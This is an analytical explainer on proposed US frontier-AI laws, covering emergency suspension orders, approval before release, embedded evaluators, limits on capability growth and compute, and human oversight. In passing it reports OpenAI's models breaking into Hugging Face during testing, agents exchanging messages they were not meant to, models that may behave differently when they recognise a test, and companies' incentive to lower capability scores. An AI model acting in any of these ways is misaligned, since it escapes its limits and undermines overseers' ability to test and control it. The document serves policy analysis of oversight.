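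The secretary may also lack the power to suspend a model early in its training. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model planned to use 10^27 operations would cross that threshold a tenth of the way through training. Before then, the company could argue that there is no frontier model to suspend, even if early tests look alarming.

### Limits on other federal action

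The July text would make section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any restriction by another agency based wholly or substantially on such a risk would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

Section 8 would give a company facing an emergency order written reasons, a hearing and fixed deadlines. This process would replace the improvised methods the government used in the summer of 2026, when export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico described that decision as the product of "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and company executives.

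Officials could try to avoid the clause by arguing that they restricted a model for a reason other than imminent catastrophic risk, such as keeping it from a foreign military. A court would then have to decide whether that was true. The clause also has the odd effect of limiting officials to section 8 when they expect an attack tomorrow, while letting them use any other power they have against a risk they consider serious but distant.

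Giving the power to one office makes it clear who is responsible, but that office might fail to act. If the commerce secretary wrongly dismissed a warning, the Pentagon and the Energy Department could not stop the model on the same grounds. The president would have to persuade or replace the secretary.

### Modified models and published weights

Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover any model made by changing the original model's weights, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), compressing it or merging it with another model. A developer therefore could not escape an order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

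The order would also cover later models trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, weights or internal representations. The bill does not specify how much is substantial. Developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order against one model could stop work on its successors, including a safer replacement. The secretary could prevent this by writing an exception into the order.

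These provisions determine which models an order covers. The order would bind only the developer, its affiliates, their successors and assigns, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. Federal injunctions use similar language and generally cannot bind outsiders who act independently.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, many of the people running the model will be strangers of this kind. The secretary could make the developer remove its own copy, stop offering the model online and stop releasing new versions. A website that kept hosting the official copy for the developer might be acting in concert with it, but a researcher who had downloaded the weights before the order and ran them on a private computer probably would not be. If 10,000 people had downloaded the weights before the order, and 99% of them voluntarily deleted their copies,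 100 people would still have the model and could make more copies.

The secretary might try to issue a separate order against a person who had a copy, but section 8 applies only to frontier developers. Someone who only ran the model would not be one. A company that fine-tuned it might be, because the bill counts the computing used in both the original training and later changes. The secretary could therefore argue that section 8 covers companies that build on published models, but not most users. An order would also do little about copies held abroad by people and companies beyond the reach of American courts.

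A narrow order from the secretary, allowing a model to run only with certain safeguards, would not help much either, because people who have the weights can often remove the safeguards by further training. For open models, an order is therefore useful mainly before the developer publishes the weights. The July text gives officials little chance to act in time, because it lets a developer publish its transparency report with the weights. A rule requiring notice 30 days before publication would be easy to enforce and would give officials time to examine the model while an order could still work.

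### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Politico report, the company took these thresholds from California law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. On that description, the government could not block a model for helping someone make nerve gas, though it could under the FRONTIER Act.

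Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, but Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) noted that the 72 hours would start only when the assessment was finished. An evaluator that found the risk on June 1 and finished its assessment on July 10 would have until July 13 to report it.

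Commerce could not stop the model itself. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to do so.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who could halt a model | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| When the halt would begin | When the developer receives the order | When the judge orders it |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber | Biological |
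| Other causes | Autonomous cyberattacks and some other crimes, loss of control | Cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Evaluators | Government license | Registration |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent risk | 72 hours after the IVO identifies it | 72 hours after the assessment ends |

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

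Anthropic's draft would also bar any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. According to Hashim, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act limits other federal action too, but it creates a power that officials can use the same day, whereas Anthropic's draft would replace existing options with a lawsuit. The critics are therefore probably right that the draft would make the government slower to act than it was in the summer, when officials restricted two models without going to court first.

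Anthropic's experience that summer also helps explain why it wanted a judge involved. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Cimino compared the court procedure to existing ones for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He added that the standard could not be so high that the government never used the power when it needed to, and that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. That last point seems to conflict with the ban on suspensions by other agencies, unless the ban covers only some of the reasons an agency might have for suspending a model.

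Mowshowitz replied that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. This is close to what section 8 does. The case for it is stronger when an order is short and partial, since the money a company would lose in a mistaken 45-day suspension is less serious than the deaths a mistaken delay could cause. But the secretary could pressure a company for political reasons just by threatening a suspension, and under section 8 no judge could ordinarily step in until there was a final order.

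Anthropic said the draft put into legislative language a framework it had published in June. In that framework, Quartz reported, Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. The framework listed four kinds of catastrophic risk, including AI that speeds up AI development. That risk is not among the draft's grounds for a halt, although Hashim credited the draft with other provisions on automated AI research, good rules on company security and ways of handling containment failures.

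After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the draft's limits on state law, and Cimino said it was probably time to revisit the thresholds for deaths and damage. On December 7, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that staff had gone beyond their intended task in writing the text and that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). In the same reply, which appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei promised to support blocking models on safety grounds and giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Such access would help officials learn about dangers inside a company, but they would still need a way to act in time.

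## The MONITOR Act and approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Under an emergency power, by contrast, a developer may release a model until an official stops it.

Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the bill on December 3, 2026, as part of what his office called a "major AI safety package." In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, he promised oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and require its approval before release. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on IVOs, rather than the government, for testing. The government could block dangerous models, and stronger state laws would stay in force.

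In September, Schiff (2026) had argued for legislation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, saying that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and must not fail again with AI. He considered truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and he wanted a law to require them at every company. Such monitors can only observe and report, while an approval requirement would also let the government hold back a model while it considered their findings.

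In July, Schiff and three other members of Congress had introduced a narrower bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), the bill would help AI companies and researchers share information about security threats, such as foreign rivals' attempts to copy American models. That information could be useful to a licensing regulator. For example, if one company discovered a new way around its safeguards, the regulator could check whether the same method worked on models it had already approved.

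Schiff will have to reintroduce MONITOR in the new Congress, and a committee may rewrite it before any vote. Its approval requirement could be strict or lenient, depending on details that Congress has handled differently for medicines and chemicals.

### Approval of medicines and chemicals

Federal drug law puts the burden of proof on the applicant. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse to approve a new drug if the tests do not show that it is safe, even if there is no evidence that it is dangerous.

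In 1960, when the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, a drug could go on sale 60 days after the application unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had no proof that thalidomide caused birth defects, but she considered the company's evidence of safety inadequate. She repeatedly asked for more evidence, and each request restarted the 60-day period. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962, after doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. That year, Congress required FDA approval before any new drug could go on sale.

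Congress made the opposite choice for industrial chemicals in 1976. A manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, but could go ahead if the agency had done nothing by then. Many companies sent little or no data on toxicity, which made it harder for the EPA to justify a restriction. In 2016 Congress required the EPA to decide on every new chemical before a company could make it. If the agency has too little information to judge the risk, it must now issue an order limiting or prohibiting the chemical.

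If an AI law let developers go ahead once a deadline passed, models could be released before an understaffed regulator had finished reviewing them. If developers had to wait for a decision, the same shortage would keep harmless models off the market. Suppose the regulator has two review teams, each needing six weeks per application. Together they can decide about 17 applications a year. If developers submit 30, 13 will still be waiting at the end of the first year, about nine months of work.

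The number of applications would depend on which changes to a model needed new approval. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the many rules that one Commerce under secretary would have to write for that bill, including a definition of a "substantial modification" to a model. That definition helps decide when a developer must publish a new report, but in a licensing law it could decide whether a company may release an update. If the definition were too narrow, a developer could get approval for a weak model and then improve it in small steps, while a broad definition might force a company to wait for permission to fix a hole in its safeguards.

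### Who has to prove what

When safety tests are inconclusive, the burden of proof determines whether a model can be released. The model stays off the market if the developer must show that it is safe, but it can be released if the government must show that it is dangerous.

A law that makes developers apply for approval before release could still put the burden of proof on the regulator, by telling it to approve every model it cannot show to be dangerous. If a statute calls for a formal hearing and does not assign the burden, the Administrative Procedure Act puts it on the party asking for the order, which in a licensing case is normally the applicant.

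An invented company, Alder, applies to release a model. The law in this example allows release only if the model's safeguards fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon. An IVO makes 5,000 independent attempts. A model exactly at the limit would fail five times on average, but chance could easily make the number higher or lower. In this example, the side with the burden of proof must prove its case with 95% confidence.

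| Failures in 5,000 attempts | If Alder must prove the model meets the limit | If the government must prove it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Release | Release |
| 2 to 9 | No release | Release |
| 10 or more | No release | No release |

Alder's model fails four times, a rate of 0.08%, which is below the limit of 0.1%. But a model exactly at the limit would fail four times or fewer in 44% of such tests, so Alder cannot prove that its model complies. The government cannot prove a violation either. The model therefore stays off the market if Alder has the burden of proof and goes on sale if the government has it.

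Both rules would lead to serious errors. If the developer had the burden of proof, the regulator would refuse a model with a true failure rate of 0.06%, which is well within the limit, about 80% of the time. If the government had the burden, the regulator would allow a model with a true rate of 0.2%, twice the legal limit, about 46% of the time.

Increasing the test to 50,000 attempts would help, because the results would then be inconclusive only if the observed failure rate were between about 0.08% and 0.12%. But the extra attempts would not resolve a doubt about the test itself. If the IVO reported that the model often recognized that it might be in a test, neither Alder nor the government could show whether the model would behave as well with real users, so the party with the burden of proof would lose again.

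The outcome also depends on the standard of proof. Suppose Alder only had to show that its model probably met the limit. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test, four failures would leave a 56% chance that the model complied, so Alder would win approval despite a 44% chance that the model broke the limit. Congress might accept that risk for a minor harm but not for a biological weapon.

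Alder might also argue that the four failures did not matter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes the risk from information a model provides if people can get substantially similar information from a source other than an AI model of this kind. If a licensing law used the same definition, Alder could claim that everything in the model's four answers was already in textbooks. Biologists would have to compare each answer with the published literature, and they might disagree about whether the model had added anything important.

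Other proposals would leave the burden of proof with the government. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the June draft of the Great American AI Act, says a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier had found too dangerous. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would need evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk. Four failures in 5,000 attempts would probably not be enough under either proposal.

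The Constitution may limit how far Congress can shift the burden of proof to developers. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required approval before anyone showed a film. It held that the censor had to prove that a film lacked constitutional protection. Courts have not settled whether publishing a model's weights counts as speech. If it does, a developer that wants to publish them could argue that the government must prove its case first. The argument would probably be weaker for a company that sells online access to a model without publishing the weights.

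### The voluntary reviews that exist now

Hashim and colleagues wrote that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. So far, that approach consists mainly of requests backed by the possibility of harsher action.

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described the order as a shift toward oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security. A later White House framework was also voluntary, and so was the pact in which Trump asked companies in September to police themselves.

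The reviews build on testing agreements between CAISI and developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024. These agreements gave the office access to major new models before and after release, but no power to delay a release.

These agreements have led companies to change their products. In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer for the user. An attacker using them could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. That same month, Anthropic reported that CAISI and its British counterpart had found a universal jailbreak serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards. In both cases, the company could fix specific flaws without anyone having to decide whether the model as a whole was safe.

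A developer that refuses a CAISI review breaks no federal law. But the summer's export controls on Anthropic's models, the clearest case of federal officials holding back a model, give other companies a reason to cooperate. The controls may also make those companies doubt that cooperation will protect them, since CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on the decision.

Most recently, the White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, which gives them about four weeks. The July FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers at least a year from the first IVO license.

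An official could check on January 1 whether each company had signed a contract with an auditor, but a contract might give the auditor only a few interviews and a folder of documents. Even an auditor with good access would need time. METR published its first review of Anthropic's August risk report in October and its second in November. Auditors who start work on December 31 may therefore not publish anything useful before spring, and by then the companies could have released new models.

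MONITOR would go well beyond this system by making approval a legal requirement. It could also help developers. A company that cooperates today cannot know what evidence will satisfy officials or whether they will change their minds a week later. A licensing law could give it a published standard, a deadline and a decision it could challenge.

### The case for a checkpoint

Licensing would make it easy to prove that a company had released a model without approval. The government would need only the release date and its own records, and would not have to show a court that the model was dangerous. The regulator would still have to make the hard scientific judgment about whether the model was safe, but it would do so before release.

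The government also has more leverage before a model is released. Once hospitals and banks have built a model into their work, an order to switch it off could do serious harm, and officials may hesitate to give one. Delaying a model that nobody depends on yet is much easier. For models with published weights, a decision before release may be the only effective one, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

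The burden of proof also affects how much developers spend on testing. Suppose Alder expects its new model to earn $300 million a month. If Alder must prove that the model is safe, spending $50 million on tests that bring approval forward by a month would be worthwhile. If the government must prove danger, Alder gains nothing from better tests and might lose by them, since they could turn up the evidence the government needs. Developers know the most about their own models, so a rule that rewards them for finding and sharing evidence could improve the science of testing faster than government research alone.

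However, a license to release a model would not cover testing or internal use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any release decision. In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. They warned that the voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to." To cover internal use, a licensing law would need a separate checkpoint earlier in development and a regulator that could find out that a company had reached it.

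### Delay, large companies and false assurance

Waiting for approval delays the benefits of a useful model. A model that can find software flaws could help attackers, but it could also help companies fix the flaws first. According to Biometric Update, the White House has warned that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States in its competition with China. A licensing requirement would not bind a foreign developer that published its weights abroad, so a long American review might leave users with a foreign model that no regulator had examined.

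*The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers a lighter system. It praises the FRONTIER Act for using private specialists' expertise and capacity and for letting Commerce intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. MONITOR would also use private specialists, so the main disagreement is about what should happen to a model while its risks are uncertain.

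Conditional approval could reduce the drawbacks of waiting. The regulator might let Alder offer its model to 10,000 identified customers for 60 days and watch for attempts at misuse before deciding on a full release. This would produce evidence from real use, which laboratory tests cannot provide. Conditional approval would work poorly for open weights, because one customer could leak them, and would be inappropriate where a single failure could kill thousands of people.

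Licensing could also protect large companies from competition. A $20 million application would hardly matter to a company with $60 billion in revenue but could be a heavy burden for a startup. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application and can waive the fee for a small company's first one. Congress could offer a similar waiver to small AI companies, though the tests would probably cost more than the fee.

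At first, the startups affected would not be very small. At the hardware speed used earlier, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A $20 million application would add about 14% to that. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would gradually cover companies with less money. A shortage of IVOs could be a bigger obstacle than the fees. An auditor with room for only one more client would have good reason to prefer a company that releases six models a year over one releasing its first.

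The most serious objection is that approval could persuade people that a model is safe when nobody knows whether it is. Khan found that even the condition on sales to the government in OpenAI's blueprint relied on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. The Washington Examiner article used the same lack of methods to argue for private verifiers over government testing at CAISI. Private verifiers may well develop better tests sooner, but a licensing regulator would have to decide on applications in the meantime, and companies would press it to accept whatever tests were available.

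Approval before release can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the Federal Aviation Administration certified in March 2017. By March 2019, two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight control software involved in both crashes. The agency let the plane keep flying for three days after the second crash, while regulators in other countries were grounding it. An AI regulator that depended on developers for its information could be deceived in the same way, and it might also be slow to admit that it had been wrong to approve a model.

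Congress kept aircraft certification despite those failures. Without it, the government would have had less information about the plane and less power to make Boeing fix it. An AI regulator could limit false assurance by publishing what the tests covered, what they missed and how confident the testers were. It could also make approvals expire. If a license lapsed after a year, the developer would have to show that the original evidence still held up against new methods of attack, and the regulator could refuse renewal without proving that anyone had been harmed.

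## The SAFE AI Act and government safety standards

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models, a job that MONITOR would leave to private organizations. Models would also have to meet safety standards written by the government. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the bill on November 19, 2026, and the discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

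Parts of the plan resemble the FRONTIER Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promised safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and due process for companies. But the draft would give the government much more direct control. Hashim and colleagues write that evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally, and that the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, which today has no regulatory powers, could require companies to limit how fast their models improve.

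The secretary could also issue emergency orders almost as soon as the law passed. Jacobs said this power was for "serious and immediate danger," which sounds close to the FRONTIER Act's imminence requirement. Binding standards could cover dangers that are serious but not immediate. If a model broke a written standard, the government could act without showing that a catastrophe was near.

The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could probably have sought damages from OpenAI for July's break-in without showing that anyone at OpenAI intended it. Courts can apply liability without a test that predicts harm, because they look at harm that has already occurred. They would still have to decide what counts as unintended when a customer gives an AI agent vague instructions.

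### Evaluators inside the companies

Other regulators already use resident inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually keeps at least two at each nuclear plant, and federal examiners work year-round inside the largest banks.

An evaluator embedded at a company could learn within a day that engineers had started using a new model, while an auditor's next regular report under the July FRONTIER Act might be six months away. The evaluator could also compare a model's behavior in tests with the company's records of the model's ordinary work, which would help show whether the model behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

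Testing before internal deployment would cover models that a company never releases, but it is hard to say when internal deployment begins. A company saves many versions of a model during training, and an engineer might start using one as a coding assistant the same day. Evaluators could not keep up if every saved version needed a government test, but if only the finished version needed one, the company could use a nearly finished version for months.

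A rule about deployment also would not cover accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. An on-site evaluator might have noticed that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, but only if the job included monitoring test environments.

Khan argued that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. But the government would have to recruit enough evaluators. Ten at each of five companies would make 50, while CAISI had roughly 30 staff in total in May. If each evaluator cost $400,000 a year, including benefits and support, the total would be $20 million, the entire annual budget that the House committee's CAISI bill would authorize, with nothing left for computing. Most federal salaries are capped at about $200,000, and AI companies can pay the same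 people several times as much.

People who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share its outlook or hope for a job there. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that it fired her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Congress could reduce the risk by rotating evaluators between companies and barring them from working for a company they had inspected, although the ban would make hiring evaluators even harder.

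OpenAI has begun a voluntary arrangement with what *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls "somewhat embedded evaluators." Because a company can end a voluntary arrangement, a legal right of access would matter most when an evaluator found something the company wanted to hide.

### What a binding standard could contain

In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate for binding standards but did not propose any specific ones. The table gives invented examples, most of which an evaluator could check with existing methods.

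| Possible standard | How an evaluator could check it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Servers holding model weights send out at most 1 gigabyte an hour | Try to send more | A thief finds another route |
| The company keeps records of its AI agents' actions for two years | Pick 50 tasks and ask for the records | Nobody reads them |
| Someone with authority to shut down agents is always on duty | Check the rosters and hold a surprise drill | That person misses the warning signs |
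| The company runs a named set of tests before internal use | Repeat some of the tests | The tests miss a dangerous ability |
| Monitoring catches 95% of planted misbehavior | Plant examples and count how many it catches | Real misbehavior is harder to spot |
| The yearly chance of permanently losing control of a model is below 1 in 10,000 | No reliable method | The true chance is far higher |

A limit on outgoing data is a good example of a simple, useful standard. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes. At 1 gigabyte an hour, a thief would need almost six weeks to copy them, which would give the company's security staff time to notice. The limit would not interfere with answering customers if it exempted the connections used to serve them.

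The monitoring standard comes closer to measuring safety because it tests whether a safeguard works. For example, evaluators could secretly add 300 examples of an agent misbehaving to the activity that the company's monitors review, and pass the company if the monitors catch at least 285. Monitors that catch only 90% of such examples on average would pass less than 1% of the time. The result would apply only to misbehavior like the planted examples, so the evaluators would have to keep inventing new examples.

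These standards could prevent harm. Rules on isolating test environments and monitoring agents in real time would have addressed the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face break-in. But a company could meet every such standard and still lose control of a model in a way nobody had anticipated.

AI regulators cannot yet enforce a limit on the probability of disaster the way aviation regulators do. Federal rules require that failures likely to destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable," which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per hour of flight. No manufacturer could confirm this by test flights, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If a plane has three independent hydraulic systems and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is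 one in a billion.

AI developers cannot do this calculation with any confidence because they don't have measured failure rates for the parts of a model that matter, and their safeguards may all fail for the same reason.

Experience does not settle the question quickly either. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of permanently losing control of a frontier model at 1 in 100, and another at 1 in 100,000. If 20 models ran for a year without such a loss, that would hardly favor either estimate, because it would happen about 82% of the time even if the higher one were right. By the rule of three, ruling out a yearly risk of 1 in 100 would take about 300 model-years without a loss. With 20 models, that would take 15 years, and companies would have replaced those models many times by then.

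### Limits on how fast models improve

The draft would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities." Hashim and colleagues considered it the first bill to directly address the pace of development and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without human help.

Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei has published a second essay on pacing the frontier that lists five things he wants in AI legislation (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

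To enforce such a limit, CAISI would have to measure capabilities over time. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR records how long people take on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

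In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold each year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. CAISI might limit a company's best time horizon to doubling every six months, or increasing fourfold each year.

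But the measurements are too imprecise to enforce a limit that tight. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, a difference equal to about a year of growth at the current rate. Over six months, time horizons would grow 3.2-fold on the current trend, while the hypothetical limit would allow them to double. With an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.5, regulators could not tell which had happened.

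A limit on growth could also give companies a reason to want low scores on their newest models, whereas they now compete for high ones. A company could lower a model's score by giving it poor tools or too little time during the test. Government evaluators could reduce this problem by running the tests themselves, if they knew how to get the model's best performance.

CAISI would also have to choose a starting point for measuring each company's growth. If a company with a 7-hour model built a 27-hour one, its capabilities would have grown almost fourfold, even if competitors had been selling 27-hour models for months. A limit based on the company's own past models would stop it from catching up. Measuring from the industry's best model instead would allow that, but the leading company's progress would then determine how fast the others could move.

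### What companies' own records show

Access to internal data would help, but the government might struggle to explain its conclusions publicly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with R&D probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its publication could speed up other developers.

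An embedded evaluator might be able to read that evidence. But if CAISI used it to slow one company down, competitors and the public could not check whether CAISI had treated all companies alike. Publishing the evidence might help other companies accelerate, which the limit is meant to prevent.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google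 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two companies may be progressing differently, but the choice of scale can also make the same progress look steady or accelerating. If a model's time horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8, its growth is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. A statute that limits the "rate of growth" without defining the unit would leave CAISI to choose one, and a company could argue for whichever made its progress look slower.

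CAISI could still enforce a loose limit designed to catch sudden jumps. If a company's time horizon rose thirtyfold in six months, evaluators would have good reason to pause development and investigate, even with large measurement errors. They would have a much weaker case against a company that exceeded a twofold limit by half.

### Limits on computing power

The draft would also let CAISI set bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models." Computing power is the easiest input to measure, because evaluators can count chips and check electricity use and operating records.

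California's SB 27, which a state senator introduced on December 7, would set a limit of this kind by capping the share of a very large developer's computing that could go to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the cap would apply to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. They support the bill because they want to slow AI development, and they have advised an organization that co-sponsors it.

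A cap on the share of a company's computing used for research would not limit the total. Under a 50% cap, a company with a million chips could use 500,000 for research, and if it bought another million chips, it could use a million. A fixed limit on the total would prevent that, but better methods would gradually weaken it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company could get almost five times as much from the same computing after 18 months. A strict cap might also slow this progress, since companies use computing to discover better methods.

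Evaluators would also have to decide which work counts as research. The same AI agent might fix a customer's billing software and improve the company's training code. The company could have an outside contractor do some of the research, so the rule would also have to count computing used on the company's behalf.

SB 27 would add a waiting period that is easier to check. For a set time after the last change to a model's weights, a very large developer could not use the model to automate frontier AI research, but could still train or evaluate it, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. If the period were 90 days and the weights last changed on May 1, the company would have to wait until July 30. This would give evaluators time to study the model before the company used it to help build a successor. Under a strict reading, even a small correction to the weights would restart the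 clock, which might discourage companies from making one.

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that SB 27 would also set minimum spending on safety and security, and that the government could eventually limit capabilities themselves. Mowshowitz endorsed the bill but said that a year earlier he would have worried too much about officials applying it badly or too aggressively. That worry also applies to the SAFE AI Act, because a federal agency that can limit computing could badly damage an industry by setting the wrong limit.

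### Human oversight of AI research

CAISI could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues concluded that this power would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research.

An evaluator could easily catch a company that had removed people from the process altogether, but defining how much oversight is meaningful is harder. Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. CAISI could require every company to keep that share above, say, 50%. But an engineer who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each, and may understand few of them.

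Requiring careful review would be expensive. If a company's agents completed a million tasks a day and people had to review 1% of them, that would be 10,000 tasks to read each day. At ten minutes per task and six hours of reading per person per day, the company would need about 280 reviewers. The largest companies could afford this, but 99% of the tasks would still go unread.

Evaluators could test the review by planting harmful changes and counting how many the reviewers rejected. They could also ask reviewers to explain changes they had approved the day before. If the reviewers could not, the company would be meeting the rule in name only. These checks would get harder as AI research became more complex, because even careful experts might struggle to judge a model's work.

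### Open-weight models

Binding standards could end the release of open-weight frontier models in the United States, even if the law did not explicitly forbid it. A standard would rule out open weights if it required developers to record how every released model is used, maintain its safeguards or be able to shut it down, because developers cannot do these things for copies that other people run.

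Liability could have the same effect. A developer might have to pay for unintended actions by thousands of copies of its model that it could not see or correct, and might be unable to insure against that risk. Researchers and small companies would lose models they could study and change.

CAISI could avoid a complete ban on open-weight models by writing a separate standard for them. Evaluators would remove a model's safeguards, train it further and test what it could then do. The developer could publish the weights if the model still lacked the dangerous abilities on a government list. But this standard would rely on tests to show that a model lacks an ability, which tests do poorly, and a mistaken release could not be undone.

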